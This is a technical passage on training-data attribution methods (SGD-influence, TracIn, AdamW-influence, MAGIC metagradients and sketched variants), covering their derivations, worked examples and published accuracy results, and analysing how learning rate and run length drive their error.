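$$\theta'_{t^*+1} - \theta_{t^*+1} = \frac{\eta_{t^*}}{b}\,\nabla \ell(\theta_{t^*}, z^*)$$

This first shift is exact. From then on both runs use the same batches, but they compute gradients at different points. Write $\delta_t = \theta'_t - \theta_t$ for the gap between them, and $g_t(\theta)$ for the batch gradient at $\theta$. Each later step changes the gap by

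$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta_t\big[g_t(\theta'_t) - g_t(\theta_t)\big]$$

While the gap is small, the difference in brackets is close to $H_t\,\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss on the original run. So each step multiplies the gap by a matrix:

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$$

Applying this at every step up to the end, then taking the inner product with the gradient of the measured output, gives SGD-influence:

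$$\hat I(z^*) = \frac{\eta_{t^*}}{b}\;\nabla m(\theta_T)^\top \big[(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t^*+1}H_{t^*+1})\big]\,\nabla\ell(\theta_{t^*}, z^*)$$

The derivation approximates the gradient as linear in the parameters at each later step and the output as linear in the parameters at the end of training.

One step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the gap by $1-\eta h$ in a direction where the batch loss has curvature $h$. If the curvature is positive and the learning rate is small, the gap shrinks, so later training partly undoes the effect of the example. Negative curvature widens the gap. If $\eta h$ is above 2, the gap changes sign and grows.

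The four points from the earlier least-squares example illustrate this. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1 and uses one point per step, in the order $(2,7)$, $(2,2)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,1)$. The run ends at $\theta = 1.194$. Without the first update it ends at 0.514, so the true effect of leaving out $(2,7)$ is $-0.680$. SGD-influence starts from $0.1 \times (-14) = -1.4$ and multiplies it by the factors from the three later steps, $0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.486$, which also gives $-0.680$. The match is exact only because the loss is quadratic, so its Hessian does not change with $\theta$.

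If the run uses $(2,7)$ last instead, no later step can shrink its effect, and leaving it out changes the parameter by $-1.194$. An influence function can't capture this difference. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that such a function depends only on the final model, so it gives identical examples the same score wherever they fell in the run. They applied a form of SGD-influence to Pythia-410M, a language model they trained on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile. Average influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. These results are estimates, and no one measured the effects by replaying the run.

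### What TracIn leaves out

TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, is much cheaper because it needs no Hessian. Its starting point is the drop in the query's loss at each step that used the example. With one example per step, these drops add up over the whole training set to the total fall in the query's loss during training. TracIn replaces each drop by a product of gradients:

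$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{t\,:\,z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\;\nabla\ell(\theta_t, q)^\top\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t, z)$$

TracIn drops the whole product of $(I-\eta_t H_t)$ factors in SGD-influence and takes the query's gradient at step $t$ instead of at the final model. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026), a paper on data selection, explains that the product is omitted because carrying each disturbance through the later Hessians would take too much computation. In the four-step example, with the parameter itself as the output, TracIn implies that leaving out $(2,7)$ would change the parameter by $-1.4$, about twice the true effect.

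*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, classes TracIn separately from removal-based methods because it keeps the training set fixed and tracks changes over training steps. On handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues compared TracIn's first-order estimate for a whole batch with the actual change in loss at that step and found a Pearson correlation of 0.978. This supports the approximation within one step, but it doesn't show how later steps affect that change.

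That may not matter much for some searches, such as finding wrong labels. Pruthi and colleagues changed a tenth of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked the images by TracIn's estimate of each image's influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and for one other method. Predicting the effect of removing training data is harder. In their arithmetic experiments, Lee and colleagues scored training blocks with gradient products from a single checkpoint, a cruder variant of TracIn, and the LDS was near zero. In the same test, a method that differentiates through every training step scored between 0.57 and 0.99.

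### Scoring every example in one backward pass

Carrying a separate gap forward for each training example would cost about as much as replaying the run for each one. The formula for SGD-influence allows a shortcut, since the same matrices appear for every example and only the starting gradient differs. Hara and colleagues therefore start at the other end. They set $u = \nabla m(\theta_T)$ and step backwards through the run, doing two things at each step $t$:

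1. For every example $z$ in that step's batch, add $\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,u^\top \nabla\ell(\theta_t, z)$ to its score.
2. Replace $u$ by $u - \eta_t H_t u$.

The vector $u$ measures how the final output would respond to a small shift in the parameters at that point of the run. For the four-step example, with $u$ starting at 1:

| Step | Example | Learning rate × gradient | $u$ | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
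| 4 | $(1,1)$ | 0.022 | 1 | 0.022 |
| 3 | $(1,1)$ | 0.024 | 0.9 | 0.022 |
| 2 | $(2,2)$ | 0.160 | 0.81 | 0.130 |
| 1 | $(2,7)$ | −1.400 | 0.486 | −0.680 |

The program can compute $H_t u$ without writing out $H_t$, by differentiating the inner product of $u$ with the batch gradient. This takes about as much work as computing a few ordinary gradients. If the run used an example several times, the procedure sums one term per use.

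A new query needs a new backward pass. Wang and colleagues avoid this by storing, for each training example, the part of the formula that doesn't involve the query: the estimated change in the final parameters, which they call a data value embedding. The score for any query is then one inner product. To compute the embeddings, they replace each Hessian with a sum of outer products of gradients, $\sum_z g_z g_z^\top$. With batch sums in place of averages, the embedding $E$ of an example then depends only on gradients and on the embeddings of later examples:

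$$E(z^*) = \eta_{t^*}\Big[g_{z^*} - \sum_{t > t^*}\sum_{z \in B_t}(g_z^\top g_{z^*})\,E(z)\Big]$$

A later example with a similar gradient reduces the embedding of $z^*$. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an early document on quantum computing, which keeps less of its influence when many similar documents follow than when few do. An accurate copy of the medical web page's dosage table late in training could likewise reduce the page's influence.

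The outer products do introduce error, though. In logistic regression, an example that the model already classifies correctly with probability 0.99 contributes $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$ times $xx^\top$ to the Hessian, but only $0.01^2 = 0.0001$ times $xx^\top$ to the sum of outer products. The two agree on average when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies of the labels, but can differ greatly otherwise. Outer products also never produce negative curvature, so the estimate misses any growth in a disturbance that negative curvature causes.

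### Carrying AdamW's running averages

All of this assumes plain SGD, in which an update is proportional to the gradient. Removing an example from the batch is then the same as shifting the parameters by its share of the update. AdamW breaks this equivalence. With $m_t$ and $v_t$ for its running averages of gradients and squared gradients, its update is

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\,g_t + \beta_1\,m_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 + \beta_2\,v_{t-1}$$

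$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = -\eta_t\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_t\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight decay, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, and the hats mark a correction for the averages having started at zero.

The SGD formula can fit badly at the first step of training, where $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\hat v$ equals its square. Every parameter with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by almost exactly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. If leaving out an example halves the gradient, the first update hardly changes, but SGD-influence predicts a shift proportional to the missing gradient. Removing the example still affects later updates through the running averages.

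Deng and colleagues derived AdamW-influence to account for this. They multiply the example's gradient by $1-s$, so that $s=0$ is the real run and $s=1$ is the removal, and they follow three derivatives with respect to $s$ together. Using a dot for the derivative at $s=0$:

$$\dot m_t = \beta_1 \dot m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,\dot g_t, \qquad \dot v_t = \beta_2 \dot v_{t-1} + 2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t \odot \dot g_t$$

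$$\dot\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\dot\theta_t - \eta_t\big(D_t\,\dot{\hat m}_t - S_t\,\dot{\hat v}_t\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication parameter by parameter. The diagonal matrices $D_t$ and $S_t$ hold the sensitivities of AdamW's fraction to its numerator and to $\hat v_t$. At the step that used the example, $\dot g$ is minus the example's share of the batch gradient. At every later step the example is absent, so $\dot g_t = H_t\dot\theta_t$.

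These equations are linear, so at each step one matrix carries the stacked vector $(\dot\theta, \dot m, \dot v)$ to the next step. Without the running averages and the scaling, this matrix reduces to $I-\eta_t H_t$, the matrix for SGD. As with SGD, a backward recurrence scores all the examples together, but it uses about three times the memory and computation.

The full calculation is still far too large for a language model, because the recurrence stores a matrix with a row for every parameter. Wang and colleagues compress the gradients with random projections, but these mix parameters and lose information about how AdamW scales each one separately. Deng and colleagues instead use random masking, which keeps a random selection of parameters and ignores the rest. For language models, they average the scores over ten such selections. They also continue to use the outer products in place of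 the Hessian.

### Three sources of error, and the tests of AdamW-influence

Deng and colleagues sort the error in such estimates into three kinds.

- **Config-level error** arises when the formula doesn't match the real training set-up, which includes the optimizer, the batches, the order of the data and the learning-rate schedule. A training log settles most of these, but using an SGD formula on an AdamW run does not go away with better logs.
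- **Algorithm-level error** comes from approximations inside the method, chiefly the assumption that gradients change linearly.
- **System-level error** comes from rounding and from graphics processors that don't always produce the same result twice. It affects an actual replay too, so even the "true" influence has some noise in it.

On a small network for handwritten digits, the error of SGD-influence was split into three parts: the part that AdamW-influence removes, the part due to a wrong estimate of the parameter change, and a remainder. After AdamW-influence corrected for the optimizer, nearly all the remaining error came from the estimated parameter change. Hardware noise and the final linear step for the loss contributed little.

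To test the scores, they replayed runs to get the true trajectory-specific leave-one-out values, and computed the Spearman correlation between these and the predictions, averaged over queries. They used a small fully connected network (MLP) and a convolutional network (CNN) on a tenth of the MNIST digits, GPT-2 on text from WikiText-2, and Llama 3.2-1B on the first 512 examples of Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. All the runs here used AdamW:

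| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| MLP | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| CNN | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| CNN | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

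The influence formula that matched the training optimizer scored higher in every case. In the reverse test, Deng and colleagues trained the MLP with SGD at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, and SGD-influence scored 0.707 while AdamW-influence scored 0.047. For the CNN, the scores were 0.808 and 0.036. So neither formula is better in general, and an auditor who doesn't know which optimizer produced a model can't tell which score to trust.

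Even with the right formula, the scores for the MLP, the CNN and Llama at the higher learning rates are too weak to rank individual documents with any confidence. Some large percentage gains also start from very low values. For example, 0.090 is six times 0.015 but still indicates almost no relation.

The tests are also small. The correlations rest on 200 replayed examples for each digit network and only 50 for GPT-2 and Llama. With 50 examples, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.14 for a single query. Averaging over 256 queries reduces that noise, but the reduction is limited because the queries all share the same 50 examples. Going by the stated batch sizes, every run was also shorter than 100 steps, while a real fine-tuning run can last thousands. The Llama run lasted 64 steps, but its learning rate was set to rise over the first 100, so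 the rate never reached its nominal value.

Masking may also have reduced accuracy somewhat. In the SGD-trained networks at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, SGD-influence scored 0.969 for the MLP but only 0.616 for the CNN. The parameters barely move at such a low rate, so the Hessian should hardly matter. The published set-up lists masking only for the CNN, so masking is a likely cause of the gap, though numerical noise could contribute. Masking was much heavier in the language models, with a dimension of 256 for Llama's roughly one billion parameters.

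### Computing the derivative exactly

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the metagradient by applying the chain rule to every training step, and it needs neither masks nor outer products. Write $w$ for the example weights. Let $s_t$ be everything the optimizer carries from step to step, which for AdamW means the parameters and both running averages, and let $h_t$ be the update, so that $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, w)$. Starting from $\Delta_T = \nabla m(s_T)$, the program goes backwards and computes

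$$\beta_t = \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top}\Delta_{t+1}, \qquad \Delta_t = \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\right)^{\!\top}\Delta_{t+1}$$

The sum of all the $\beta_t$ is the metagradient, with one entry for each training example. The computation has the same structure as the backward pass of Hara and colleagues, with $\Delta$ in place of $u$, but software derives each step's matrices from the actual update, so they include the true second derivatives and AdamW's scaling. An example's weight also applies every time the run uses that example, so the score estimates the effect of leaving it out of the whole run, not just one update.

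The backward pass needs the intermediate states in reverse order. The REPLAY algorithm supplies them without storing them all. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on collecting data for imitation learning, describes the algorithm as saving a few checkpoints and re-running the updates between them.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same starting point and data order. With 1% removed, the LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, where earlier methods reached about 0.25. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, after instruction tuning, where earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predicted losses were also about the right size. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC, another approximation to the influence function, were so far off in scale that they had to be rescaled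 for the plots.

Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. An auditor trying to explain one wrong dose could manage that much computation for a fine-tuning run, but hardly for the pretraining of a large model.

The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the metagradient only a little. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Developers can often find a smooth variant, though this may take some work, and they have to do so before they train the model. They can also train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this leaves out the data used in those early steps.

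### Sharing the cost between many queries

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, published in September 2026, describes a procedure that reduces computation for an auditor with hundreds of queries. Each query's metagradient is one row of a matrix $Y$, with a column for each training example. MAGIC computes one row per backward pass. Because differentiation is linear, a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their rows. The procedure computes $B$ of these weighted sums of rows, where $B$ is smaller than the number of queries, and estimates every row by its projection onto the space they span. Finding the projection takes one additional forward pass through training for each weighted sum.

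There are two versions, which differ in how they choose the mixtures. MAGE minimizes the total squared error over the matrix, while SPELL gives every query equal importance. The tests compared the scores with 300 retrained models at each removal size. For 500 queries and 1% of the data removed, SPELL's average LDS was:

| Model and data | 50 mixtures | 100 mixtures | Exact, 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
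| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2-style model, TinyStories | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |

SPELL did better than the other affordable methods in the comparison, but a fivefold saving roughly halved the accuracy.

MAGE's overall error across many queries can be low even when its estimates for individual queries are poor. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries and 500 mixtures, its error over the whole matrix was 0.45% of the matrix's size, but the average relative error for a single query was 45%. The figures differ because a quarter of the queries accounted for 99.2% of the matrix's squared size, and MAGE reconstructed those almost perfectly. An auditor whose query was among the others could therefore get a very poor estimate.

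The algebra comes close to offering an error bound. Because each estimate $\hat Y_q$ is a projection of the true row $Y_q$,

$$\|Y_q - \hat Y_q\|^2 = \|Y_q\|^2 - \|\hat Y_q\|^2$$

An upper limit on the length of the true row would therefore give an upper limit on the error. The measurements alone don't bound that length, and computing it directly requires the full backward pass that the method is meant to avoid. The error limit would also cover only the difference between the sketch and the exact metagradient, not the difference between the metagradient's prediction and the result of retraining.

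### An exact derivative is still a first-order prediction

A second pass through the least-squares example shows how much a metagradient can differ from the effect of removing a point. With the four points in the same order, the parameter ends at 1.543. Skipping both updates that use $(2,7)$ brings it to 0.764 instead, so the true effect is $-0.779$. The metagradient predicts $-0.647$, which is 17% too small in magnitude, even though the arithmetic is exact and the loss is quadratic.

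The error has the same cause as in convex models, where influence functions were too small. On the second pass, the curvature from the point $(2,7)$ multiplies the earlier disturbance by 0.6, but this factor is absent from a run that never uses the point. The final parameter is a quadratic function of the point's weight, but the metagradient extrapolates in a straight line from weight 1 to weight 0.

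Removing more data moves further from the point where the derivative applies. Ilyas and Engstrom found that estimates became less accurate as they removed more of the data, up to 20%. In the tests of sketched metadifferentiation, the exact metagradients for CIFAR-10 scored 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. On TinyStories, the score stayed above 0.99 for both percentages in a fine-tuning run of 256 steps with a low learning rate, so a linear estimate can remain accurate when training changes the model gently.

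Over a long run, the derivative can grow too large to use. Lee and colleagues tried to compute metagradients through all 30,518 steps of training an 86-million-parameter model from scratch. The running derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% at each step of the backward pass, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$ over the full run. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can only represent numbers up to about $10^{38}$, so 44.7% of the block scores overflowed.

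They then capped the running derivative to keep every score finite. The LDS was 0.217 with one random seed and 0.168 with another, but with only 12 retrained subsets per seed, neither value was distinguishable from zero. Capping changes the derivative, so this didn't test the exact one. The exact values would hardly have done better, though, because a derivative too large for the computer to store implies that removing a single block of 512 tokens would change the loss far more than real removals do.

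## How learning rate and trajectory length set the error

Every estimate that tracks a removed example's effect through training picks up a small error at each later step, and the steps after that shrink or enlarge it. The scores that overflowed over 30,518 steps are an extreme case of this problem. For plain SGD, one exact equation describes how the error develops.

### The error recursion

As before, let $\delta_t$ be the true gap between the run without the example and the actual run, and let $\hat\delta_t$ be the gap that SGD-influence predicts. The prediction changes at each step by $\hat\delta_{t+1} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,\hat\delta_t$. The true gap depends on the real difference between the two gradients, which is the Hessian's prediction plus a remainder $q_t$:

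$$g_t(\theta_t+\delta_t) - g_t(\theta_t) = H_t\,\delta_t + q_t$$

The remainder exists because the Hessian itself changes between $\theta_t$ and $\theta_t+\delta_t$. For a small gap, it is about half the third derivative of the loss times the square of the gap. Subtracting the predicted gap from the true one gives the error $e_t = \delta_t - \hat\delta_t$, which follows

$$e_{t+1} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,e_t - \eta_t\, q_t$$

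The error is zero just after the removal, because SGD-influence gets the first shift exactly right. By the end of the run it is

$$e_T = -\sum_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}\big[(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\big]\,\eta_t\, q_t$$

So each step adds an error proportional to its learning rate and roughly to the square of the gap. Later steps then multiply that error by the same matrices that multiply the gap. For a quadratic loss, $q_t$ and the error are both zero, as in the least-squares example.

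The learning rate affects each new error both directly and through the gap, which starts out proportional to the rate. Halving the rate throughout a run halves the initial gap and cuts each new error to about an eighth of what it was at the original rate. The ratio of each new error to the gap falls to about a quarter.

### A run that stands still

An invented model with one parameter shows how large the error can get. Its actual run sits at $\theta = 0$. At one step, the gradient of example $z^*$ exactly cancels the gradient of the rest of its batch, so without $z^*$ the parameter would move to $\eta$. In every later step the gradient is $-\theta^2/2$. The actual run stays at 0 because the gradient there is zero. The Hessian, $-\theta$, is zero there too, so the linear estimate of the gap stays at $\eta$ until the end. The true gap grows:

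$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\delta_t^2$$

| Learning rate | Later steps | Estimated shift | True shift | Error as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.199 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01005 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0105 | 5% |

While the error is small, it is about $\eta^2 n/2$ times the estimate after $n$ steps. A learning rate ten times lower therefore allows a hundred times as many steps for the same relative error. The top and bottom rows have the same total learning rate, $\eta n = 10$, but one estimate is off by 99% and the other by 5%. The error also accelerates, because a larger gap has a larger square. At a learning rate of 0.1, the true shift reaches 0.39 after 150 steps.

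An auditor could not detect this from the quantities that SGD-influence uses. Every later gradient and Hessian along the actual run is zero, as it would be if the loss were completely flat, in which case the estimate would be exact. The two losses differ in how the Hessian changes away from the run.

To see what curvature does, add $h\theta$ to the later gradients, so that the loss has curvature $h$ at zero. After 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.1:

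| Curvature $h$ | Estimated shift | True shift | Error as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00052 | 0.00055 | 6% |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.133 | 33% |
| −0.1 | 0.164 | 0.241 | 46% |

With positive curvature, the gap shrinks so fast that later steps have almost no effect, and the relative error levels off near 6% however long the run continues. Even slight negative curvature makes both the gap and its error larger. The effect of a long run therefore depends on whether later training damps or amplifies the disturbance, and in a deep network it usually damps some directions and amplifies others.

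### Varying the learning rate and the remaining steps

Deng and colleagues tested both factors on their two digit classifiers, which they trained for 78 steps, one pass over 4,992 images. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true trajectory-specific leave-one-out values at five learning rates. Each column uses the influence formula that matches its optimizer.

| Learning rate | MLP, AdamW | CNN, AdamW | MLP, SGD | CNN, SGD |
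|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.349 | 0.389 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.090 | 0.707 | 0.808 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.294 | 0.511 | 0.939 | 0.599 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.791 | 0.968 | 0.613 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.969 | 0.616 |

At the highest rate, the AdamW scores are almost useless. The same nominal rate hurts the scores more under AdamW than under SGD, probably because AdamW moves a parameter by an amount close to the learning rate even when the gradient is tiny. Lowering the rate always helps for the MLP, but for the CNN it stops helping and can even hurt. As the rate falls, the CNN's SGD score peaks at 0.808 and then settles near 0.61, so some other error, probably from the masking, must dominate at low rates.

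Using the wrong optimizer's formula also causes error that a low learning rate does not remove. When Deng and colleagues split the error of SGD-influence on an AdamW run into its sources, the share due to the optimizer mismatch grew as the learning rate fell. At low learning rates, nonlinearity contributed little error, so the mismatch accounted for most of what remained.

They also measured how the error depends on the number of steps remaining after an example is used. For AdamW runs at learning rates of $10^{-3}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$, they computed the length of the parameter error vector and the rank correlation among the examples in a single batch. The error was larger at higher learning rates throughout the run, and it shrank as fewer steps remained. For examples used in the last few steps, the within-batch correlation was nearly perfect at all three rates, even $10^{-3}$, where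 the correlation for the whole run was only 0.205.

The error vector shrinks partly because a lower learning rate makes the whole shift smaller, which would happen even if the error stayed the same fraction of the shift. The correlations don't have this problem, but a sweep along one run can't separate two explanations for how they change. An example used late in the run has few steps after it, and by then the model has already learned most of what it will learn.

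The GPT-2 experiments offer a cleaner comparison, because they include runs of different lengths. With blocks of 256 tokens, a batch size of 32 and three passes over the data, 512 blocks take 48 steps and 1,024 blocks take 96. The rank correlations for AdamW-influence were:

| Learning rate | 48 steps | 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.672 | 0.327 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.787 | 0.471 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.810 | 0.785 |

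Doubling the trajectory length roughly halved the correlation at the highest learning rate and hardly changed it at the lowest. The recursion predicts this interaction. The scaling from the one-parameter example does not carry over, so an auditor can't use $\eta^2 n/2$ to choose a safe number of steps. In that example, halving the learning rate and doubling the steps would make the estimate more accurate, but here the correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.471. The longer runs also contained more data, and the masks and outer products in the estimate add their own errors.

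### How fast two runs drift apart

Three years earlier, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, had traced the failure of influence estimates to the growing distance between the two runs. They proved that this distance grows at most exponentially with the summed learning rate, $\sum_t \eta_t$. To test whether it grows nearly that fast in real networks, they continued training partly trained copies of BERT, a language model, and ResNet, an image classifier. They continued each run twice, once as normal and once with extra weight $\varepsilon$ on 16 training examples, keeping the batches and all other randomness the same.

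The distance did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then at a slower, steady rate. In the slower phase, a straight line fitted the logarithm of the distance well, with $R^2$ of at least 0.9 for BERT. The fitted slopes were between 30 and 130 per unit of summed learning rate. At a slope of 100 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the distance would grow by a factor of 2.7 over 1,000 steps and a factor of 22,000 over 10,000 steps.

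A linear estimate can be exact even when the runs separate exponentially. SGD-influence would predict the gap exactly if the loss were quadratic with negative curvature. Exponential growth is dangerous because $q_t$ contains the squared gap, so a tenfold growth in the gap makes each new error a hundred times larger. The measurements also suggest nonlinearity, because the slopes depended on $\varepsilon$. In a linear system, a larger $\varepsilon$ would scale the whole curve up without changing its slope.

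In a second experiment, Schioppa and colleagues reduced the weight of one training example at a time by a hundredth of its loss and continued training. They used 32 training examples and 16 test examples, and repeated the experiment nine times with different examples. For BERT, influence scores from the starting checkpoint predicted the changes in loss well for the first few steps, but the correlation then dropped quickly and fluctuated around zero. For ResNet, the correlation started lower and declined steadily.

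They conclude that influence scores predict the effect of only a limited amount of further training. The result fits that conclusion but doesn't establish that the linear approximation is the cause, because the scores were computed only from the starting checkpoint, without tracking the disturbance through later steps. Methods that do track it might stay accurate for longer.

### Choosing how far to look ahead

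Developers who use influence to choose training data also face the trade-off between information and error. Deng and colleagues study a procedure that scores each candidate example by its estimated effect on the validation loss $K$ steps later, then trains only on the best-scoring candidates. Increasing $K$ lets the score include more delayed effects but also accumulates more approximation error.

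They trained the MLP for 20 epochs with AdamW. At each step they drew 64 candidates and kept 32, and they tried look-aheads of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps. The setting with the lowest test error was:

| Learning rate | Best look-ahead $K$ |
|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 5 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 10 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 25 |

The best horizon lengthens as the learning rate falls, as the error analysis predicts. At $10^{-4}$ the best horizon is the longest one tested, so the true optimum could be longer. But the model also changes less in each step at a lower learning rate, so an example's useful effects take more steps to appear. The best horizon might therefore have lengthened even with a perfect estimator.

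Deng and colleagues also compared this procedure with offline selection, in which the developer completes a reference run, scores every example over the whole run, and retrains on the best ones. Short look-aheads did at least as well in all four settings. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on half of the candidate examples from Tulu3, a dataset of instructions and answers, the test perplexity was 1.886 with a short look-ahead and 1.957 with offline selection (lower is better). When they kept 80% of the candidates, the perplexities were 1.933 and 1.939, a difference well within the noise.

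Offline selection is also at a disadvantage because its scores describe the reference run, while the retrained model follows a different one. The comparison therefore supports using short horizons for data selection in practice, but it is weak evidence about how much error a long horizon causes.

### MathaMAGICal: exact derivatives over long and short windows

The estimates in the digit and GPT-2 experiments used masks and approximate Hessians, which leaves open whether an exact derivative would stay accurate over a longer run. Lee and colleagues tested this with MAGIC on models trained from scratch on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts, verbal procedures and code traces. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. Lee and colleagues kept 200 add-then-multiply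 problems for testing, and measured influence on the loss for the answers to such problems.

Their model with 86 million parameters learned the skill well, solving 189 of the 200 problems after 30,518 steps. As the previous section described, the running derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step on the way back through this run. Such a rate looks harmless over a short stretch:

| Steps of the backward pass | Growth at 0.4% per step | Growth at 0.5% per step |
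|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| 5,000 | $5\times10^{8}$ | $7\times10^{10}$ |
| 30,518 | $10^{53}$ | $10^{66}$ |

A derivative that starts near 1 would reach the limit of 32-bit arithmetic after about 22,200 steps at the slower rate and 17,800 at the faster one. Since the backward pass starts at the end of training, overflow would leave the first 27 to 42% of the run without usable scores. The 42% figure is close to the 44.7% of block scores that overflowed.

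Storing larger numbers would prevent the overflow, but the derivative would still grow. When Lee and colleagues reran an affected model with identical weights and capped the running derivative, the share of non-finite scores fell from 25.3% to zero, but the capped scores still failed to predict the results of retraining. Capping may even have damaged the ranking. If the cap shrinks the whole vector by a different factor at different steps, the scores of early and late blocks are no longer on the same scale.

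Changes to the training procedure did not solve the problem either. The slope of the square root in AdamW's update grows without limit near zero, so the software adds a small damping constant inside the root. With the constant raised to $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-2}$, the model solved none of the 200 test problems. Clipping the gradients during training or using the Muon optimizer preserved the model's ability to do the arithmetic, but under no setting in the sweep did the model both learn the arithmetic and give stable scores for the full run.

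Short windows worked much better. For each one, Lee and colleagues loaded a saved checkpoint, continued training for a small number of steps, and scored only the blocks used in those steps. They then removed random sets of 1% of the blocks and retrained from the same checkpoint. For the 86-million-parameter model:

| Steps in the window | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
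| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

The top and bottom rows differ in batch size as well as number of steps, so the contrast between them does not show the effect of length alone. At this model size, every window with 512 blocks per step lasted 25 steps. A window with 64 blocks per step scored 0.08, but it may also have been longer than most. If it used the same total amount of data as the 25-step windows, it lasted 200 steps. Lee and colleagues therefore do not name either factor as the main one. They did not run a window with 512 blocks per step for 100 steps, which would help most to separate the two factors.

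The last three rows do hold the batch size at 256, and in them the LDS falls steeply with length. This comparison still does not fully isolate the effect of length, because a window with four times as many steps also processes four times as many blocks, counting repeats. Removing 1% therefore deletes about four times as many contributions to the updates.

The failure at 400 steps probably occurred because the loss was no longer close to linear in the weights of the removed blocks. Overflow can't explain it. If the derivative grew there at the rate measured in the full run, it would be only five to seven times larger at the start of the window than at the end, well within the range of 32-bit arithmetic. An auditor therefore has no reason to trust scores from a window of this length just because they are finite and moderate.

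For the larger model, with 152 million parameters, four windows of 100 steps with 512 blocks per step all did well. Each test used 48 retrained models and eight queries:

| Stage at the start of the window | Test problems solved | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

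These windows had the same learning rate, length and batch size, but one of them was clearly less accurate, with individual queries as low as 0.777. So learning rate and trajectory length don't determine the error on their own. This is consistent with the recursion, where $q_t$ also depends on how quickly the Hessian changes, which can differ between stages of learning. With only one run of the larger model, it's hard to tell whether these estimates are generally less accurate when a skill first appears.

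Exact derivatives can work over a complete training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reports an average LDS of 0.91 over ten seeds for a ResNet-9 trained from scratch on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. But the method needs smooth training, and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes how to modify training procedures to make them smooth. In the arithmetic experiments, a damping constant of zero gave non-finite scores even in a short window, while $10^{-6}$ gave an LDS of 0.96. So the usable trajectory length also depends on such details of the training procedure.

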